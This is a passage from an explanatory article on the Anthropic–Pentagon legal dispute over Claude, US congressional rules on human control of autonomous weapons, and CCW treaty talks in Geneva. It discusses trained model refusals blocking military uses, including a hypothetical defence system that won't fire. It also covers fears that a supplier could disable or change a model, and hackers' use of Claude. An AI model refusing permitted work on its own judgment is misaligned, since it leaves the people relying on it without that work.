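The rulings concern different laws, so they don't formally contradict each other. They are harder to reconcile on the facts, since Lin doubted that the Pentagon's fear was genuine and the appeals court found it reasonable in its September decision. That finding doesn't establish that Anthropic would have tampered with Claude. Neither case settled whether Claude is reliable enough for use in an autonomous weapon or how much control a person should have over such a weapon.

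The September ruling may affect other companies too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision expands what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their status. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers, but its concern is reasonable because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the possibility of an unwanted refusal is enough to make a company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could make a similar case against many of these developers.

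### Should a supplier have a say?

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can replace a president or a member of Congress but can't replace the head of an AI company. The company's staff don't see secret intelligence, have no place in the chain of command and won't answer to the families of soldiers who die because the company's limits stopped a system from working. If a commander faced a missile attack and the defence software wouldn't fire because its supplier considered the use too autonomous, a rule meant as a precaution would put the crew at risk. Because only a few companies make the most capable models, limits that they all adopted could also become national policy without a vote.

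The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Katsas raised the related problem that testing today's Claude can't show what a later version will do, since the military will soon need newer models and AI will be very different in three months. On this view, the Pentagon is more concerned that a future version might come with limits it doesn't know about than that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle.

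Anthropic's argument starts from a company's ordinary freedom to refuse a sale. A manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses and may decide that a particular use is unsafe, even if the customer is a government and the use is legal. Claude was unreliable enough that the GTG-1002 hackers had to check every result. In a fully autonomous weapon, nobody would check the model's choice of target before the weapon fired. Anthropic also argued that it cannot control its models once the military has deployed them on classified systems, so it could not shut them off in the way the Pentagon feared.

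The company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that if the government didn't trust Claude, it could stop buying it. Dunbar added that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures before using a designation. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly.

The government's argument is a strong reason not to buy Claude but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security threat, because the Pentagon can choose another supplier without doing so. The government could answer that a contractor might use Claude to write software for a weapon, bringing any hidden flaw into the Pentagon's systems even if the Pentagon bought nothing from Anthropic. That risk is real, but it also applies to other companies' models. Katsas called Claude "unpredictable", and Axios notes that other companies' models are also hard to understand. If these traits make Claude unsafe in military systems, they are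 also a good reason not to let any such model choose targets by itself.

The argument from democracy also depends on who in government makes the decision. A law passed by Congress has a much better claim to represent voters than a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, partly in secret. Anthropic tried to fill a gap in the law with its exclusions, but a contract is a poor way to do that because its limits last only as long as the contract does and apply to only one company.

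Trump's June memorandum largely turns the Pentagon's position into policy for all suppliers. It bars companies from having the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not significantly change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, but agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

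A rule against remote shutdown is sensible for a system that soldiers rely on in combat. The wording could be harder to apply to a model trained to refuse certain tasks. The model might block some uses even if its developer has no remote access to it, and it is unclear whether that would break the rule. Requiring approval for changes lets the military test an update first, but it could delay a fix for a dangerous fault.

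### Congress tries to write the rule into law

Congress sets much of US military policy through an annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal year 2026 version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them intended to speed up adoption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also required the Pentagon to create a standard way to assess AI models and a committee of senior officials to develop policy for the most advanced ones. These provisions were mostly instructions to write policies.

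In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more specific rules for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would turn the directive's review process into law and require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, and collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

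Most of the text came from a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also included much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's amendment requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite the amendment, citing the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

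The amendment's provisions require a person to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, but they don't clearly require anyone to approve each strike. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would stop the Pentagon from eliminating people from the kill chain, which is true only in this limited sense. A weapon that gave its operator two seconds to react could comply and still leave the operator without useful control, and jamming could remove even that chance to intervene.

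The bill's record-keeping requirement may be its most useful part, because it could settle questions such as what role Maven played in the Minab strike. The records would help the public only if the Pentagon released its findings. Better testing would also need money, but the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational testing office, which has an important role under the bill.

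The committee's text would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several other Democratic proposals, so it would provide only part of what Anthropic had asked for in its contract.

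None of this would keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to the committee's summary, the bill would allow a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton also added a study of whether AI causes troops to lose essential skills.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a looser version, also in June. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems and consider many of the issues in the Senate bill, but would leave more of the details to the department. The committee's published draft sections include a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Pentagon could issue a directive to satisfy the House text and rewrite it a year later, while the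 Senate's requirements would remain until Congress changed them.

In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include strong safeguards in the final bill. The bill was not yet law when a new House text appeared on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes requirements for autonomy in uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The Senate committee's rules on human judgement, record-keeping and nuclear launches are broader than these equipment-specific sections, but they will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass them and the president signs them into law.

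## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons?

Whatever Congress decides will apply only to the US armed forces. The main talks on rules for all countries take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The Convention is mostly a framework, and its members add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The newest protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

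Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to all members of the convention and works by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. Critics call this a de facto veto, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But anything the group adopts has the consent of the United States, Russia, China and India.

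### A text that nobody vetoed

In 2023 members asked the expert group to write the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The group met for 30 days over three years. It adopted a non-binding report on 4 September 2026, after the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock" and hold one more evening session.

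Its basic idea is to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The clearest version is an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the group had provisionally accepted by December 2025. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise can't be used lawfully. It also prohibited those whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on target types, area, duration and the number of attacks, and a way to switch the weapon off in time.

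Most of these prohibitions repeat existing law, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal to use. The ban on unpredictable effects was the most useful because engineers could test for it, but it was not in the final report. The table shows what else changed, mostly as delegates described it a week later at a preparatory meeting. Their remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of that meeting.

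| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Making or acquiring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph removed |
| A weapon that significantly changes its own mission settings | A person should have to intervene | No such measure |
| Legal review after someone modifies a weapon | Recommended | Removed |
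| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

The paragraph on manufacturing shows how the need for consensus can weaken a text. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, In den Bosch explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The weaker "should" risked diluting duties that states already had, so he deleted the paragraph.

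Another passage, which called for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, was removed twice. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the chair had dropped it. Most of the wording was back by June, but the group removed it again in September. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed major changes at the last minute.

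### An argument about word order

Israel supported changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". It argued that people could read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control while a weapon operates. Singapore gave the example of an air-defence system that has only seconds to react, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Britain added that some controls that keep a weapon lawful are not human.

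Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that letting people exercise it "directly or indirectly" could reduce the human role to a formality.

The ICRC took a position between these, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate. It said the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but people must control its effects in each attack. The dispute is smaller than it sounds, because neither wording requires a person to approve every strike. Under both, a commander could send out an autonomous weapon after limiting where, when and what it may attack. The loss of detail about those limits in September mattered more than the order of the words.

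### Which systems the text covers

The December draft defines an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon and the ICRC do. Before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to another United Nations transcript. A weapon with an automatic mode would therefore count as autonomous even if its makers meant crews to use the manual mode.

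He also gave the phrase "specific group of targets" much the same meaning as it has in the Pentagon's directive. The definition therefore seems to exclude a weapon sent against one particular formation but include one that searches for any tank.

Decision-support systems like Maven fall outside this definition too. A 2024 draft included weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, which came closer to covering cases in which a person's approval means little. Article 36 (2024) welcomed this as a way to close a loophole. The December 2025 draft omits that wording, and even the 2024 draft excluded systems that are not weapons.

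The December draft doesn't mention language models, but its definition covers any "technological components" that work together with a weapon. It would have covered the Russian swarm, with its planned onboard language model. It would also cover a drone orchestrator if the drones it directs select and attack targets themselves. Article 36 (2025) had warned that the words "integrated combination" might apply only to functions inside one physical unit, which would have left out many swarms. The chair later changed the phrase to "functionally integrated", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The definition doesn't cover a model that only writes a weapon's software, although it may cover the finished weapon.

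### What the main countries want

Russia argues that existing law is enough and told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. It also asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons, and suggested specialist subgroups for the legal and technical questions. These requests are sensible, but they would postpone a treaty.

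China's position is less clear. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a next step acceptable to everyone, which commits it to very little. In 2022 it proposed banning a narrow class of weapons, defined partly by being impossible to stop once they had started. That ban would not cover most weapons under development.

In 2025, Ukraine sided with China, Russia and the United States on keeping the word "lethal" in the name of the weapons under discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Many other countries wanted to drop it because the law of war applies whether or not a weapon kills. This disagreement over wording doesn't show how Ukraine would vote on a treaty, but its front line depends on drones, so it has reason to be wary of new limits.

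India wanted to keep talking and avoid stigmatising the technology. Turkey said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. France could accept negotiations but was willing to compromise, while Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand wanted a mandate to negotiate. Singapore doubted the value of a treaty that the states with the most advanced weapons refuse to join. The ICRC's delegate said repeatedly that the time for preliminary discussion was over.

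### From 163 votes to no treaty mandate

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument". Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for it, nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. A similar resolution in 2025 had 156 supporters but asked only for work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

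The 163 countries that voted in favor may not all want a treaty, because an "instrument" could also be a set of guidelines. A better measure of support for one is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty.

The decision was up to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

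Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, which kept Schialer's timetable but not his commitment to a protocol. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after that work.

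The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. There is some progress, since the experts now have to write an instrument and not just its elements. But the United States or Russia can block a binding version in 2028, as they did this year. Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, but according to ThePrint, in den Bosch had already said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed.

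### Leaving Geneva

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the consensus rule, as states have done before. When the Convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, a group of states led by Canada negotiated one outside it in 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. More than a hundred countries joined each treaty, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

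The landmine ban still affected countries outside it, because it made mines harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. Such bans have less influence when a country feels threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them outside Geneva, and South Korea and India also warned against splitting the effort. A treaty negotiated outside Geneva could ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want such a ban, but the Geneva report does not include one. The countries most likely to build these weapons would not join an outside treaty. After 2028, supporters may be more willing to proceed without those countries, because a second failure in Geneva would leave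 supporters with little to lose.

The comparison with mines is also imperfect because a government can count its landmines and blow them up in front of witnesses, but it can't do that with software.

### Approving a weapon that changes next month

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Officials examine the weapon's design, test results and intended use, and can limit approval to certain settings, such as the open sea.

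Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews. Turkey stressed in September that it would review weapons only under its own obligations.

Such a review can quickly go out of date when a weapon's software changes. Suppose officials approve a drone that attacks a vehicle only when its software is at least 90% confident that the vehicle is a tank. In tests, it mistakes 2 of 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks. A month later, crews complain that it misses camouflaged tanks, so a programmer lowers the threshold to 70%. The drone now finds more tanks but also mistakes 30 of 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks. It looks the same as before, but the approval on file no longer describes how it behaves.

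Reviewing every change would be impractical. If programmers update the drone weekly and a review takes two months, the lawyers will always be about eight versions behind. The December draft recommended a new review only for changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets or on its expected effects. That would cover the lower threshold but not a new map display. An armed force could also run the same tests automatically after each update and call in the lawyers only if mistakes rose above an agreed level. But the expert group dropped the draft's recommendation in September, so it still has to settle which changes need a new review.

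### What an inspector could check

Even a good internal review by a state doesn't reassure its rivals. Two drones that look identical may differ only in one file, which their owner can replace after an inspector leaves. The December draft relied on states to investigate themselves, with no outside inspectors.

Arms-control researchers have suggested using digital fingerprints to check the software in a weapon. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A state could deposit the fingerprint of its approved software with an international body without revealing the software. After a disputed strike, inspectors could compute the fingerprint of the software in the weapon and see whether it matched. This would answer Turkey's objection to sharing source code. But a match wouldn't show that the approved software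 was any good, and a state could give inspectors a weapon with the approved software in place of the one it had used.

The same technique can protect records of an attack. The control system would log what the operator saw, what the operator approved and when, and immediately send the log's fingerprint to the outside body. The state could keep the log secret but couldn't alter it later without detection. That would help an inquiry into a strike like the one in Minab, if the state agreed to open the log. It can't prevent a state from falsifying the record before sending the fingerprint, or ensure that the operator spent more than a second on the approval.

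Limits on place and time are easier to check because violations can leave evidence outside the software. If a rule allows a drone to search for targets for one hour within 10 kilometres of its launch point, wreckage 40 kilometres away suggests a violation, whatever code the drone was running. But such a rule needs numbers, and the ICRC pointed out in September that the draft set no maximum area or time.
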